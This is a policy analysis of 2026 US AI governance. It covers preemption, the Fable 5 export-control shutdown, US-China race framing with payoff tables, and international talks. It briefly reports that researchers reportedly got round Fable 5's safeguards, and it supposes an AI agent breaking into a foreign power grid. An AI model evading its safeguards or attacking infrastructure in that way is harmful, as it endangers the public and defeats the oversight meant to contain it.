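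The elections of November 2026 changed the terms of the negotiation over preemption. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 senators, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act now proposes "floor preemption", which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte has not yet accepted the change. Even with a floor, there could be disputes about which law is weaker. If a state required accident reports within 24 hours but only from the three largest developers, a court would have to decide whether its law was more protective than a federal law that gave ten developers three days to report.

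Each side's preference for a venue seems to depend partly on who controls it. If a Democratic Congress passed strict rules, some Republicans who now want one national standard might argue for states' rights instead. An analyst can test this by checking whether the same people still want preemption after the federal rule becomes stricter.

### Federal access to models before release

The Trump administration was also creating its own controls. An order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invited developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but the industry and David Sacks objected,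 according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The final order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that evening. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the department feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had exposed only minor flaws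 that other public models could also find.

Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) criticises the private negotiation and recommends public criteria, written evidence and a 30-day limit on emergency orders. This shutdown lasted 19 days, so the limit would not have shortened it, but public criteria might have prevented it or made it easier to defend.

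OpenAI also restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that the government had vetted. In August the administration completed its access framework but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. After what happened in June, developers may well agree, because refusing a voluntary request looks riskier when the government can switch off a product the same day.

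The federal directive withdrew a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, which goes far beyond the disclosure duties in SB 53. The federal government's dispute with the states must therefore also be about which government regulates developers and whether the rules are public, as well as how heavy the burden should be. Anthropic's position is consistent with this, since it accepts that government should be able to block unsafe models but wants a statute that sets out how.

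### How a race frame turns a safety rule into a gift to a rival

Trump's December order said that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win the AI race. The same reasoning can change who the opposing sides are in a dispute over a testing rule, even if the rule stays the same.

1. A sponsor proposes that American developers allow 60 days of outside testing before each release. The public would be safer, and a few developers would bear the cost.
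2. An opponent points out that the rule does not bind Chinese developers.
3. The opponent counts each day of testing as a day on which China catches up.
4. The opponent treats a lead in AI models as a lead in military and economic power.
5. The whole nation is now the victim, the sponsor is to blame, and the remedy is to drop the rule or override any state that adopts it.

Framing AI safety rules as a risk of losing to China turns a concentrated cost into a diffuse one, in Wilson's terms. A voter who had no reason to care about a developer's expenses may care a great deal about that risk.

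The third step depends on what the rule lets developers do during testing. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best downloadable model, which is Chinese, was about three months behind the best closed models. If American developers keep working while outsiders test, a 60-day delay would reduce a 90-day lead to 30 days, and later delays would not reduce it further. If they also had to wait before using each model to build its successor, they could lose up to 60 days with every model, and the whole lead by the second. Chinese testing requirements would offset some of the loss.

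Opponents of federal controls can use the race frame too. Officials cited China to justify the withdrawal of Fable 5, but RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that the administration's limits on releases could hand Chinese rivals a victory. The race frame does not by itself favour lighter rules, because it does not establish whether a country loses more by moving slowly or by letting its rival use what it has built.

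### The argument of *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri disputes all three assumptions behind this belief.

Abiri disputes three assumptions behind AI deregulation. The first is that a lead in AI lasts. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and sees no sense in trading permanent safety for such a brief advantage. The second is that rules slow innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though much of the research comes from environmental regulation, where a delay of a few months seldom decides anything. The third is that deregulation makes a country safer. Abiri expects deregulation to spread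 tools for propaganda and hacking, then for biological weapons, and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control.

The strongest argument against holding back also starts from the short lead. A country that is three months ahead could lose its lead after a few delays, and three months could matter enormously if the leading model can find weaknesses in a rival's defences or speed up research on its successor. A brief lead at such a moment might become permanent, and the country that held back would then lose influence over how the world uses AI, including any later safety agreement.

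Rapid copying also weakens the case for acting alone. Suppose an American rule keeps a model from helping people make biological weapons, but three months later a Chinese model that anyone can download can do the same. The rule has delayed the danger by three months, which may help if governments use the time to prepare, but is much less than the rule's sponsors promised. In the earlier worked example, this is a low value of r, the share of the risk that a rule removes.

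Abiri's argument is strongest for rules that protect a country from its own developers' mistakes. Requiring developers to secure a model against theft slows a rival down, and requiring them to keep control of AI agents prevents accidents whatever China does. The opposing case is strongest against long-lasting limits on capability that only one side adopts. In much of the public debate, people treat these rules and limits as a single question, although a person could consistently support the security requirement and oppose the capability limit.

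### When each side would stop if the other did

Two invented tables show the core of the disagreement. Each country can restrain its developers or race. If neither races, both score 0. The danger lowers each country's score by 4 if one races and by 6 if both do. A country that races alone also gains points for its lead, and the other loses the same number. The American score comes first in each cell.

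In the first table the lead is worth 3:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| US races | −1, −7 | −6, −6 |

If China restrains its developers, the United States does best to do the same, because a payoff of 0 is better than −1. If China races, the United States does best to race too, because −6 is better than −7. China faces the same choice. Each government would restrain its developers if it thought the other was more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, so the main obstacle is mistrust.

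In the second table the lead is worth 5:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 0, 0 | −9, 1 |
| US races | 1, −9 | −6, −6 |

Now each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both end up at −6, although both would prefer 0. Neither can rely on the other's promise not to race, but inspections could help. Suppose that when inspectors catch one country cheating, the other resumes racing at once and both score −6. A country then does worse by cheating than by complying if inspectors catch cheating more than about one time in seven. If the lead were worth 10, they would have to catch it more than half the time.

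Which table applies depends on the value of the lead. If the value is below 2, a country should restrain its developers even if its rival races, which is roughly Abiri's position. Between 2 and 4, it should stop if the other does. Above 4, it should race regardless, and a leader who thinks the danger is a hoax will race for any lead. The two countries may also value the lead differently, and if one is determined to race, the other will race too if its payoffs match the first table.

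### Evidence from talks, chips and distillation

Governments' statements cannot show which table applies, because in both tables each country gains when the other stops, and so has a reason to say that it would stop too. Better evidence would be a government accepting inspections of its own data centres, or giving up something valuable before its rival did. It would also help to know whether a government that proposes limits while it is ahead repeats the offer when it is behind.

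The talks so far don't meet that standard. The two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start them. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. A country intending to race would also want that insight. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that negotiators met in September and discussed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a communication channel.

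Such a channel is useful whichever table applies. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, the US government would want a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that Trump's confidence in America's lead gave him more freedom to hold talks, but that an arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

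Neither the United States nor China has yet built what an AI safety channel between them needs. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American developers to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal testing centre has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China requires safety tests and protections against loss of control, but it divides supervision among several agencies and has no central testing body. Its rules are some evidence that it will accept the burden of safety rules even if the United States does not do the same, though the Chinese government also has other reasons to supervise chatbots, since it censors the internet.

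American decisions on chips do not fit a determined race either. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. A government that valued its lead above everything else would probably not have approved the sales. Chip makers wanted customers, while members of both parties in Congress wanted a ban, so the United States was not acting as the single player shown in the tables.

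Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, further complicates the race frame. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese progress depends partly on American releases, so an American delay would also slow China and would shrink the American lead less than the race frame implies.

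In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would cover deploying restricted models overseas but exempt technology already public through open-source releases. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but a country trying to protect its lead might write the same rules. The United States might likewise have restricted Mythos 5 for either reason. A limit on what a company may build, at home as well as abroad, would be much clearer evidence that a government is willing to stop.

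The American access framework does not apply to open models once developers have released them, so it does little about China's best ones. Experts told Axios that this could give Chinese developers an edge over American companies that submit their closed models for review (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Framing AI as a race reveals a real gap in the rule's coverage, but that gap could justify extending the review to Chinese models sold in America as easily as it could justify abandoning the review.

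### The EU and countries without frontier developers

The European Union relies on access to its market for influence over foreign companies. Its AI Act applies to them if people in the EU use their systems' output, and the Act's most demanding duties start at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Chun and colleagues describe the hope that companies will follow European rules everywhere and that other countries will copy those rules. Their example of copying is weak because the Philippine privacy law they cite dates from 2012, four years before the EU adopted the regulation it supposedly copied. European governments also have industries to protect, and France lobbied for exemptions that would help its domestic developer Mistral.

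Countries without frontier developers would share the danger in either table but could not win the lead, so they have the clearest interest in restraint by both powers. They also need access to the models. The United States still keeps Mythos 5 from foreign organisations, including those of its allies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that nobody outside the unpublished access framework knows whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its release. If the framework ends such arrangements, countries that want to examine a model for themselves may have to rely on Chinese models they can download.
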